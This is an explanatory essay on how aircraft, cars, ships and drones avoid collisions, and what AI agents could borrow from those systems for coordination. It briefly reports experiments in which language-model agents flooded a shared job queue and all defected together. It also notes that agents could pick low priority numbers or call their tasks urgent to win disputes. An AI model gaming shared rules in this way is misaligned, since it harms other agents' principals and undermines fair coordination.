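The message "Do not climb" works because up and down mean the same thing to both crews. Left and right, however, depend on which way each aircraft is facing. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn to their own right or both to their own left. If one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. Katz and colleagues write that the best message is less clear when the paths cross at an angle.

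ACAS Xu, a version for drones that can advise turns, therefore has a second table just for messages. Its designers solved another Markov decision process, in which the actions are the messages the leader could send. In flight, the leader looks up its own turn and then which turn to forbid the other aircraft. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, reports that the newer variants of ACAS X had no approval for European airspace as of April 2025, so this method has much less of a track record than the vertical one.

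Turns also create a compatibility problem. An interoperability standard excerpted by GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards, rules out any system that would take the senior role in coordination but can only advise turns. Such a system could not coordinate a climb or descent with TCAS.

A third aircraft makes things harder again. TCAS first finds an advisory for each intruder separately. If they all point the same way, it issues the strongest, and if they don't, it falls back on special rules. ACAS X compares costs instead, as in this example from Asmar:

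| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with respect to intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost with respect to intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Worst case | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the penalties for each action across both intruders favors a climb, which resolves the conflict with the second intruder but leaves a serious one with the first. ACAS X instead compares the worst case for each action and advises a descent. The computation this requires grows only in proportion to the number of intruders.

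When more than two aircraft are involved, messages still go between pairs, and they can conflict. An aircraft in the middle may receive "do not climb" from one neighbor and "do not descend" from another. Its only compatible choice is to level off, which works if both neighbors move away. But leveling off may lead it straight into a nearby aircraft that has no collision-avoidance system, so ACAS X does not allow a level-off when such an aircraft is too close vertically.

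Protection is much weaker when more than two aircraft meet. With three aircraft, all carrying ACAS X, the risk ratio was 0.082, compared with 0.0019 for two. This is acceptable in aviation because such encounters are rare. Asmar cites an analysis that found 3,803 encounters with more than one intruder in nine months, nearly all involving just three aircraft. AI agents may routinely meet in larger groups, where a rule that works well for pairs could be less effective.

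### How much has TCAS helped?

In simulations, TCAS cut risk 8-fold when one aircraft had it and 62-fold when both did. The 62-fold reduction is close to the 64-fold reduction ($8\times8$) that two independent safeguards would give if each cut risk 8-fold. These estimates depend heavily on the simulated conditions. In Asmar's simulated encounters, TCAS on both aircraft cut the risk of a near collision almost 400-fold.

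Safety also depends on how the crews respond. When one crew in an ACAS X pair reacted two seconds later than the system was designed for, the risk more than doubled. A crew can also do the opposite of what TCAS advises, as one did before the Überlingen collision of 2002. ICAO cites simulations in which ACAS Xa led to about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS version 7.1.

The actual collision record is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much TCAS contributed. The collision rate for jets has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, and TCAS came into broad use only in the mid-1990s. In between, controllers gained radar that showed each aircraft's altitude and ground computers that warned them of conflicts, and training improved. The current rate is also based on very few accidents. At 75 million flight hours a year, one collision per 650 million hours is about one every nine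 years.

In January 2025, an American Eagle jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years. TCAS is designed not to issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and Katz and colleagues say it performed as intended. They see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

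In the United States, private and other general aviation aircraft collide about once per 4 million flight hours, about 160 times the rate for jets. Most lack collision-avoidance systems, but they also fly by sight more often and crowd around small airports, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of TCAS either.

### Nuisance alerts

A system that warned of every possible collision would be easy to build, but pilots would soon ignore it. The FAA and the airlines rejected several designs in the early 1970s because they would have produced too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports, although the equipment worked in staged tests.

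TCAS has had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Early versions often issued alerts when one aircraft was climbing and another descending, even though both crews planned to level off at neighboring altitudes. TCAS might tell the descending crew to climb. Pilots disobeyed most of these advisories, and controllers found the ones they did follow disruptive. Version 7.0 therefore started with a milder instruction to reduce vertical speed, announced as "Adjust vertical speed, adjust." Some pilots increased their vertical speed instead, so version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off."

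In Asmar's simulations, ACAS X pairs had fewer near collisions than TCAS pairs, even though they raised alerts in 22% of encounters, compared with 50% for TCAS. The improvement came largely from waiting to alert until an encounter was more likely to be dangerous. This is difficult for TCAS because it relies on simple straight-line projections.

### What could AI agents copy?

The small vocabulary is probably the easiest feature to copy. There are only two possible prohibitions, which leaves little to misread and nothing to negotiate. It also helps that a TCAS unit has to check for a message before it chooses a direction. Paliskara and colleagues used a software check in the same way, to make their ordering agents read their messages before checkout.

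A fixed tie-break is just as simple, because it only requires each participant to have a unique number. It is fair enough for aircraft because climbing and descending cost the two airlines about the same. With the three agents told to rewrite one program in three different languages, the user whose agent had the lowest number would get the language they wanted. Somebody would also have to assign the numbers, because an agent that could choose its own would have a reason to pick a low one.

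Constraints are useful because the sender does not need to know much about the receiver. For example, some aircraft cannot climb at high altitude, so they could not follow a command to climb, but they can still level off if told "do not descend". A coding agent could similarly tell another "do not change what this function returns" without knowing what the other agent's principal had asked for. Choosing the constraint is harder for software, because any climb is compatible with any descent, but whether two edits are compatible depends on the code around them. Software is more like turning than climbing in this respect, and ACAS Xu needed an extra table for turns.

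TCAS helps the aircraft that carries it even if the other aircraft has only a transponder. Some of the designs from around 1970 protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment, so the first airline to buy such a system would have gained almost nothing. TCAS uses transponders that airliners and many private aircraft already carried for air traffic control. A protocol for AI agents would spread more easily if its first users could benefit before other agents adopted it, by relying on records those agents leave anyway, such as the change history of a shared codebase.

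## Would shared conventions keep language-model agents out of each other's way?

When two TCAS units pick the same direction, they compare addresses to determine which one reverses, a rule engineers built into every unit in advance. This rule is a *convention*, meaning that each participant does best to follow it as long as the others do. AI agents could adopt conventions too, and would then need to communicate very little.

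The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in his book *Convention* (1969). He started from situations in which people want to coordinate their choices and can do so in more than one way. Choosing a side of the road is the simplest case. In each cell below, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
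| A keeps right | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

A driver who thinks an oncoming driver will probably keep left should also keep left. That expectation is the only reason to choose left over right, and once every driver shares it, nobody gains by keeping right.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can sometimes form the same expectation without talking, because one option, which he called a focal point, stands out. When he asked people where they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station. In 1992, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed coordinating artificial agents more deliberately, by having their designers work out "social laws" in advance and build them in.

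### When each wants the other to yield

Drivers don't care which side of the road they use, but they do care who goes first. Suppose two cars reach a narrow junction at the same time. If both yield, they creep through slowly. If only one yields, it loses less than the other gains. If neither yields, they crash. Game theorists call this *chicken*.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
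| A goes | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

There are two stable outcomes, and each driver prefers a different one. With nothing to tell them apart, the drivers can only gamble. In equilibrium, each goes with a probability $p$ that leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding:

$$4(1-p)-10p = 2(1-p)+p,\qquad p=\tfrac{2}{13}.$$

They then crash in about 2.4% of meetings ($p^2$), and each gets 1.85 on average.

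A traffic light does better by showing green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver getting green half the time. The driver with the green light expects the other to stop, so the payoff is 4 for going and 2 for yielding. The driver with the red light expects the other to go, so the payoff is 1 for waiting and −10 for going. Both do best to obey, nobody crashes, and the average payoff rises to 2.5. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann named this kind of arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*, in which an outside signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring it if the others follow it. The signal could also be a coin toss or a clock, as long as the players trust it.

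A driver may still run the red light if the other driver seems likely to stop. If the other stops with probability $q$, running the light is the better choice when $4q-10(1-q) > 2q+(1-q)$, which happens when $q$ is above 11/13, or about 85%. An agent that always backs down to avoid damage therefore gives others a reason to ignore the signal.

The traffic light also fails if drivers have too little to lose from a crash. If the crash payoff is 1.5 instead of −10, each driver does better by going, whatever the other does. Agents with contradictory tasks, like those in the migration experiment, may likewise do better by proceeding whatever the other agents do.

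### When agents bring different conventions

A convention prevents conflicts only among agents that share it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. In each simulation, an emergency vehicle approached the two models' cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each trained model chose a move, such as changing lanes. Their moves blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models without this training.

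Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the experiment's design almost guaranteed it, since drivers taught to pull over to opposite sides will usually block the road. We can learn little from the test about how often deployed agents hold incompatible conventions, or whether a current model would work out which country it was driving in. The base models' result is perhaps more interesting, because their shared defaults were nearly always compatible even though they had made no agreement either.

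The same clash could easily arise in software. One company might train its coding agents to claim a file before editing it, while another trains its agents to edit first and resolve conflicts when merging. Each rule works among agents that share it. If the two groups work in one codebase, the second will edit files that the first has claimed.

In a newer test with much stronger models, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave agents nine small cooperative games with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. In one game, the first agent sees a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. Both gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first agent can signal by turning on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal. With a shared code for the light, they would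 earn 10 points. Without one, a guess would average zero points, so the first agent should remove the wall, which guarantees 5.

Several models used the light anyway. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither code was inherently better, but chose "on" for cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, took "on" to mean dog and called this the natural convention. Other agents, which wrote a complete strategy as code, often relied on alphabetical order. This can give agents different answers if they work in different languages. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

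Models also overestimated how well they could predict copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time in the ordinary game. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical model, that rate fell to about 5%, and it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. More capable models did not reliably do better. For example, the small Qwen3-14B far outperformed the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

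Agents did better with a short written rule that told them to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary code or interchangeable roles. They consistently removed the wall, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But the rule also made agents too cautious in games where they should have developed a convention as they played.

The easiest solution would be for agents to ask each other which convention they follow, but these games forbid it. Most software agents can send messages, so the failure rates probably overstate the danger in a shared codebase. But an agent will ask only if it takes into account that its partner might have a different convention, and several of these models failed to take this into account.

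### Why copies of one model collide

Shared habits make coordination harder when agents need to do *different* things. Smyrnakis and colleagues' two drones kept changing height together even though their payoffs didn't conflict, since each earned 1 when they flew at different heights and 0 when they flew at the same height. A convention like "fly low" wouldn't help them, because the rule has to assign them different heights.

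Language-model agents make identical choices on a larger scale. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents free to write fiction about anything repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

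Choosing at random would have helped with the branches, but less than one might expect. If 30 agents each pick one of 1,000 names at random, the probability that all the names differ is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{29}\left(1-\frac{n}{1000}\right)\approx 0.644,$$

so at least two agents clash about 35.6% of the time. There are 435 pairs of agents, and each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching. On average, fewer than half a pair would clash, compared with 153 pairs among the 18 agents that chose the same name. To bring the risk below 1%, the agents would need about 43,000 names.

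A smarter model could not beat the 35.6%. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that when identical agents choose simultaneously and nothing tells them apart, they are most likely to all choose differently if each picks every option with equal probability. Only a longer list of names, or some difference between the agents, would improve their chances. They do worse without randomness. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that truly identical decentralized agents then provably fail to reach the best outcome in games that require different choices.

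An agent shouldn't supply the randomness by thinking of a name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked individual agents to choose any letter of the alphabet, and the agents overwhelmingly chose A. Agents that can run code should use a random-number generator.

Similar choices do more damage when agents compete for a scarce resource. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Asking more often is a sensible way for a single agent to get ahead, but it stops working when every agent does it.

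Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. That should reduce duplicate choices, but it also brings back the problem of incompatible conventions.

Telling agents that they face copies of themselves helps only some models. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models this and had pairs of copies play one-round games without exchanging messages. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike. Several small open-weight models did well when the players needed to match, but scored below −0.5 when they needed to differ. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. However, the researchers queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, so a capable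 model may have used the numbers to decide which copy took which role.

Role labels are useful only with a rule for how each role should act. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a Qwen model collect eight balls. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With the randomness of the model's output set to zero, the pair never finished, because after each clash both moved to the same new ball. This happened even when one was called Leader and the other Follower, since those labels don't specify which balls each should take.

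The researchers then told each agent to work out whether the targets had to be shared or divided, put them in a common order, and take the part its role indicated. In a larger set of tests that allowed some randomness, agents given these instructions succeeded on divided targets 99.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% for agents using ordinary reasoning and 72.7% for agents that tried to predict each other.

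Self-driving cars have had similar trouble. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of cars from the same company blocking each other at narrow junctions and in parking lots. The researchers attribute this to the cars' identical strategies, which gave neither car a reason to take a different role from the other.

### Back-off, priority or taking turns

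Computer networks have long used *random back-off*, which doesn't require devices to identify one another. A device whose message collides with another waits a random time before trying again, and doubles the range of possible waits after each further collision.

Suppose that a queue accepts a request only if exactly one agent asks in a given second. If each of 30 agents asks with probability $p$, a request gets through with probability $30p(1-p)^{29}$. When every agent asks every second, nothing gets through. The best choice is $p=1/30$, which gets a request through in about 37% of seconds. Doubling the wait after each failed request lets the agents approach a suitable rate without knowing how many others there are. In Anthropic's queue, this would have removed most of the 2.4 million requests, though it might not have got more than 117 jobs through because the queue's capacity was limited.

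Random back-off doesn't guarantee that a conflict will be resolved by a fixed time. Two drones that choose between two heights at random in each round have a one-in-eight chance of still being at the same height after three rounds. That risk would be intolerable for airliners, but it would hardly matter for agents choosing a branch name.

*Fixed priority* avoids the waiting because both agents know immediately that the one with the lower identifier goes first. Qi and colleagues object that such rules fail when the other agent doesn't follow the same ones. Two agents could then both claim priority. The rule is also unfair to the agent with the highest identifier, which loses every dispute and may never get access to a busy resource.

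A simple fix is to reshuffle the order for each dispute. Every agent could combine each agent's identifier with the name of the contested file and the date, run the result through a standard scrambling function (a hash), and give priority to the agent with the lowest output. All the agents would compute the same winner, but over many disputes each would win about equally often. Agents must not be able to choose the inputs, or they could search for ones that let them win.

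Agents without identifiers can draw lots instead. Each generates and announces a long string of random bits, and the strings set the order. This takes one round of messages and works as long as every agent draws honestly.

*Taking turns* is the most visibly fair convention. Two drivers who alternate at the junction average 2.5 each, the same as with a traffic light. But they have to meet repeatedly, remember whose turn it is, and agree on who goes first, which requires its own tie-break. An agent that exists for one task may never get a second turn, so turns would have to be recorded for its principal instead. Repetition alone also doesn't ensure cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if they cooperate, agents that could talk settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

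Equal turns can also be the wrong goal. An urgent security fix should get the last testing machine before a trivial repair does. Within a team, the release manager can rank the two tasks. But when agents work for unrelated principals, any rule that favors urgent tasks gives every agent a reason to call its task urgent. A lottery is probably fair enough for small, frequent disputes. If losing even one dispute could do serious harm, the principals should agree on the order or have someone decide it.

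### What would make an identifier trustworthy?

All of these rules except back-off become easy to cheat if agents can invent identities. A user who starts 100 agents gets 100 tickets in the lottery. Under fixed priority, an agent could keep restarting until it got a low number.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier and making information about the instance available to those who deal with it. An identifier for each instance suits tie-breaking, because a model's name would not distinguish the 30 agents in Anthropic's experiment, just as the name of an aircraft type would not distinguish two Boeing 747s.

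A number alone is easy to copy, so the issuer could bind it to a secret cryptographic key that the agent would use to sign its messages. Others could check the signature without learning the key. The issuer would also have to give each agent a unique number, stop agents from choosing their own, and cancel the identifiers of agents that had shut down or lost control of their keys. Preventing the 100-ticket problem would require linking each identifier to a principal, so that the rule could count principals as well as agents.

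Software agents are harder to identify uniquely than aircraft because, as Hammond and colleagues observe, AI systems are easy to duplicate. If someone copies a running agent along with its signing key, the original and the copy can both produce valid signatures under the same identity. The company running the agents could keep the keys outside them and issue a new identifier whenever an agent is duplicated, but other participants would then have to trust that company.

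A shared codebase needs less than this, because its owner already controls the accounts and can give each agent a number when it joins. An open market or network is harder because no single owner admits the participants.

### Conventions that nobody designed

Agents might develop conventions for themselves. Ashery and colleagues tested this with a naming game in populations of 24 agents, all running the same model. They repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each proposed one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and their instructions did not mention that they belonged to a population.

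Every population eventually settled on one letter. Three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so by the fifteenth round, and even populations of 200 agreed.

The winning letter sometimes depended on a bias that developed as agents interacted. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose Q and M almost equally often, but after two meetings they leaned toward M. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing both times, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, returned to Q only 45% of the time. These differences accumulated until the population favored M, so testing one agent at a time would have missed the bias.

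Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival name. Depending on the model and the name, the share needed to get everyone else to switch ranged from 67% down to about 2%, which is one agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations were even less stable, and abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that the models might be reproducing results from their training data, since the naming game is a well-known experiment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game on 12 smaller open-weight models, ten of which usually formed a convention. When every agent saw the names in the same order, six models formed one by 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Records survive for five of those six, and they show that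 the agents matched from the start, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, those five still agreed, but took 75 to 129 interactions. The agents seem to have shared a preference for certain names and also adjusted their choices somewhat.

This is useful if any common answer will do, but it is weaker evidence that agents can *negotiate* a convention, particularly with other companies' agents that have different preferences. It was also fragile, since describing the agents' personas in a table instead of a sentence stopped one model, Phi-3, from forming any conventions.

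Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point, the share of agents that must insist on a new name before the rest adopt it, for seven models. It was 20% for two of them and 30% or more for the other five. In comparable human experiments, it was 21–25%. Human results are therefore a poor guide to how many stubborn agents it takes to change a convention among language-model agents, though results from these small models may not apply to current frontier models.

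Both studies rewarded agents for matching. Conventions about who yields would probably be harder to develop, because the agents would need different roles and each would prefer the better one. Who shaped the conventions would also matter more. A company that ran a sizable share of the agents in a market, all with the same fixed habit, could unintentionally act as a committed minority. A habit about how to name a branch would do little harm, but if the habit concerned whose order goes first, that company's customers could gain while everyone else lost.

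## How do cars, ships and drones tell each other where they are going?

A convention about who yields helps only if both sides know in time that their paths will cross. A driver can't see around a corner, and a drone operator planning tomorrow's delivery can't see a flight that hasn't taken off. Vehicles and their operators therefore send messages about three things: where they are, what they intend to do, and what they ask of others or agree to.

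The car industry uses nearly the same division. SAE International's standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), covers sharing state, sharing intent and seeking agreement on a plan. FAME, an EU-funded project, reproduces the definitions in its glossary entries *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) and *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025). Another entry, *Prescriptive cooperation*, covers orders.

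| Class | Meaning | Example | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status | "Here I am, and here is what I see." | A roadside unit reports a pedestrian near a crosswalk | Nothing |
| B: intent | "This is what I plan to do." | A car announces a lane change, and the car behind slows down | Nothing |
| C: agreement | "Let's do this together." | Two cars settle how to merge | Accept or reject the plan |
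| D: orders | A command from an authority | An operations center directs a car in its fleet | Obey, under an earlier understanding |

A car may still depart from a plan it has agreed to in class C, and every car has to drive competently whatever the others do. In practice, it can also be hard to distinguish sharing intent from making an agreement. In Häfner's *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023), a car that wants to change lanes can announce this and watch its neighbors' planned paths. If a neighbor changes its path to make room, the car can infer consent without receiving an explicit acceptance.

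The TCAS message "do not climb" is closest to class D, because a rule fixed in advance requires the receiver to obey it. But the sender is another aircraft with no general authority over the receiver.

### Cars: position and speed, ten times a second

V2X ("vehicle to everything") is radio communication between vehicles, and between vehicles and road equipment. In the United States it centers on the *basic safety message*. Another SAE standard, J2735, defines the message's format. An equipped car broadcasts one about ten times a second to receivers within roughly 300 meters. The message contains a temporary identifier, the time, and the car's position (with its likely error), speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle, brake status, length and width. An optional part can add a predicted path, but this only extrapolates from how the car is turning now and doesn't include the driver's plans.

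Suppose car A approaches a crossroads at 15 meters per second (54 km/h). Car B approaches from the side at 20 meters per second and has a stop sign, and a building hides each car from the other. When A is 60 meters from the crossing and B is 80, both are four seconds away. They are $\sqrt{60^2+80^2}=100$ meters apart, well within radio range. If A's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², A needs

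$$15\times1.5+\frac{15^2}{2\times6}\approx 41\ \text{meters}$$

to stop. The warning therefore has to come at least 2.75 seconds before the crossing. Without it, the driver might first see B when A is 15 meters away, with one second left.

A's computer could warn the driver immediately, but B may be about to stop. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², B needs 67 meters to stop. At 80 meters, B's messages are the same whether its driver will stop or run the sign. B reaches the 67-meter point 3.3 seconds before the crossing, so A's computer can wait about 0.6 seconds, or six messages, to see whether B starts to brake. ACAS X benefits from the same kind of waiting. If B announced that it would stop, A's computer wouldn't have to guess, but human drivers don't report their intentions in advance.

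Anyone with a suitable radio could broadcast a false position, so each message carries a digital signature and a certificate showing that an approved authority has admitted the sender. A permanent certificate would let a stranger with a few roadside receivers follow a car around town. In the American design, a car therefore gets about 20 certificates a week, none of which names the owner, and switches between them every few minutes. Several organizations hold separate parts of the records, so no single one can trace a car, but together they can revoke a misbehaving car's certificates. Changing certificates also prevents cars from taking turns yielding, because they can't recognize each other from earlier encounters. Even with a valid signature and certificate, an admitted car can still send false data.

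Evidence that V2X prevents crashes is fairly limited. In 2012, the US Department of Transportation began a trial with about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The radios and warnings worked in ordinary traffic, but two equipped vehicles in a fleet of that size rarely crash into each other, so the trial could not measure how many crashes the warnings prevented. In 2014, the US road-safety regulator estimated that two warnings, one for crossings and one for left turns, could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and 1,083 deaths a year if every vehicle in the country had them.

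The radio helps only when both cars have it, so its benefit grows slowly at first. If a fraction $p$ of cars has the radio, and having it is unrelated to crashing, both cars have it in only $p^2$ of two-car crashes. New cars replace roughly 5% of the American fleet each year. Five years after every new car had the radio, about 25% of all cars would have it, but only about 6% of two-car crashes would involve two equipped cars. Early buyers would gain little, so adoption depended on a mandate, and the proposed American mandate failed.

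Status messages can reduce this problem when they include what the sender detects around it. A roadside camera can report a pedestrian who carries no device, and an equipped car could do the same for an old car without a radio. *CoSafe* (2026) goes further by giving a roadside unit central control over some of the cars within its range. Automated cars upload their positions and planned paths, and the unit sends a safe path back to any car whose plan it judges unsafe.

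### Ships and aircraft

Large ships under way broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through AIS every two to ten seconds. Every six minutes they add a destination and arrival time, which the crew enter by hand. A nearby captain can learn from this that a ship intends to go to Rotterdam, for example, but not which side it will pass on.

Aircraft use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which sends their identity, position, altitude and velocity, updating the position about twice a second. Drones have a similar system called Remote ID. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) points out that neither system was designed to convey what an aircraft will do in the next few seconds.

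Many small aircraft have no ADS-B transmitter. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight that would give the owners of these small aircraft a reason to install one. Crewed aircraft that did not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final version was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline.

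Tying priority to visibility is also attractive for AI agents, since an agent that had not announced its work could lose its claim to go first. The rule works less well when the silent party can't detect the one it must yield to, as when a pilot struggles to see a small drone. This may be less of a problem for agents, because they can usually look up a public record.

### How do competing drone companies share the sky?

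Delivery drones from rival companies fly in the same low airspace, with no controller to separate them. The companies coordinate through unmanned traffic management (UTM), in which a *service supplier* plans each flight and exchanges data with the other suppliers. The supplier can be the drone company or a firm it hires. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548, sets out how suppliers plan flights and exchange data before takeoff. It leaves separation in flight and last-second avoidance to other systems.

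1. The supplier describes the flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with an outline on the map, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time. This is the flight's *operational intent*.
2. It asks a shared *discovery service* which other flights might be in that area at that time. The reply identifies the suppliers responsible for them and how to contact them.
3. It asks those suppliers for the exact blocks, and receives a version number with each.
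4. It checks for overlaps and changes its plan if it finds one.
5. It files the flight with the discovery service, attaching the version numbers as proof that it has seen the current plans. If one is missing or out of date, the service rejects the filing.

The discovery service checks only that the supplier has looked at the relevant plans. The supplier is responsible for working out whether the flights conflict. InterUSS, an open-source project that provides software for the service, tests this check by filing an overlapping flight without the earlier flight's version number. To pass, the service must reject the filing and list the earlier flight in its reply.

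Suppose company A has filed a flight between 50 and 80 meters up, from 14:00 to 14:06. Company B plans to cross the same place between 65 and 95 meters, from 14:04 to 14:10. Two blocks conflict only if they overlap on the map, in altitude *and* in time. On each scale, the intervals $[a_1,a_2]$ and $[b_1,b_2]$ overlap when

$$\max(a_1,b_1)<\min(a_2,b_2).$$

Here $65<80$ and 14:04 is before 14:06, so both drones could be between 65 and 80 meters for two minutes. B's supplier moves B's flight to 14:06–14:12 and files the new plan. Meanwhile, A has delayed its flight to 14:03–14:09, which changed that flight's version number, so the discovery service rejects B's filing. B's supplier fetches A's new plan and finds a three-minute overlap. It raises B's block by 20 meters, to between 85 and 115, and the filing succeeds. Neither company learns what the other is delivering or to whom.

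In this example, the company that files later has to move. Under F3548, regulators decide whether some flights take priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. In NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*, operators could sometimes negotiate to share an overlapping block without replanning. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft from the drone company DroneUp, describes an American agreement with two priority levels, due to take effect by March 2026. Operators who want the higher level must justify it to a committee. This addresses everyone's incentive to call their own task urgent, but it requires someone to run the committee.

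ASTM estimates that planning flights this way cuts the chance of a mid-air collision by a factor of 100 to 1,000, under assumptions similar to those in its safety analysis. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray from their plans. It doesn't cover drones outside the system or most encounters with crewed aircraft.

### Which parts are central?

The companies plan their own flights, keep the details on their own computers and resolve their own overlaps, but they all rely on one shared record of the airspace. Rios (2024) explains in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* that several organizations can host synchronized copies of the discovery service. The copies behave as one database, so a query to any of them gives the same result. This protects the system if one copy fails, and it meant that the industry did not have to "pick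 a winner" to run the service.

An authority also issues the digital passes that suppliers need to contact each other, and suppliers have to show that their software follows the standard. Clark (2024) reports in *2024: Uncrewed operations have arrived!* that operators around Dallas–Fort Worth were qualifying through InterUSS's automated tests. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a proposed rule that would put such data services under FAA oversight. UTM therefore decentralizes decisions but depends on central institutions for records and admission.

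The shared record can also become a bottleneck. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Jessen (2025) simulated two suppliers in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*. A sudden airspace closure forced 40 planned flights to replan, while a drone already in the air drifted off its plan and had 60 seconds to file a new one. Each successful filing changed the airspace picture, so suppliers in the middle of a check had to start again. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds, half the time the airborne drone had to file.

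First come, first served also favored the faster connection. At first, one supplier's flight was always rejected, and its chances improved only as Jessen slowed the other supplier's link to the discovery service. Companies could respond by moving their servers closer, which would help them win airspace without making anyone safer. The simulated suppliers could not negotiate or reroute, and Jessen tested only one scenario, so the cause matters more than the exact times. He suggests adding a mechanism to prioritize or synchronize filings. AI agents can submit requests much faster than people, so a similar register for them would probably need such a mechanism from the start.

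### Is it enough to know where everyone is?

*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (Romani de Oliveira, Pinto Neto and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways for aircraft to cross a simulated grid. In the first, the aircraft exchanged no messages and followed right-of-way rules. In the second, a central program planned every route. In the third, the aircraft had an agreed order of priority and negotiated with each other at every step for the next stretch of airspace.

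The Boeing team ran 13,840 traffic patterns with three aircraft and 122,415 with four. Only aircraft that didn't exchange messages got stuck in endless loops or came too close to each other, and they came too close only in patterns with four aircraft. The central plan gave the shortest routes but took by far the most computing. Negotiated routes were somewhat longer. The researchers admit that their right-of-way logic was incomplete, so more complete rules might do better. But they argue that local rules can't resolve every encounter among several aircraft unless each aircraft has a unique priority.

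Knowing other aircraft's positions is more useful when the airspace limits where they can go. Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, trained simulated aircraft to fly through corridors that merge and split. The aircraft observed their neighbors' positions but exchanged no plans. Even in congested networks, a backup safety system would have been needed less than 5% of the time. The corridors already determined much of what an intent message would have contained. However, the simulation gave every aircraft accurate and prompt positions, which real broadcasts don't always provide.

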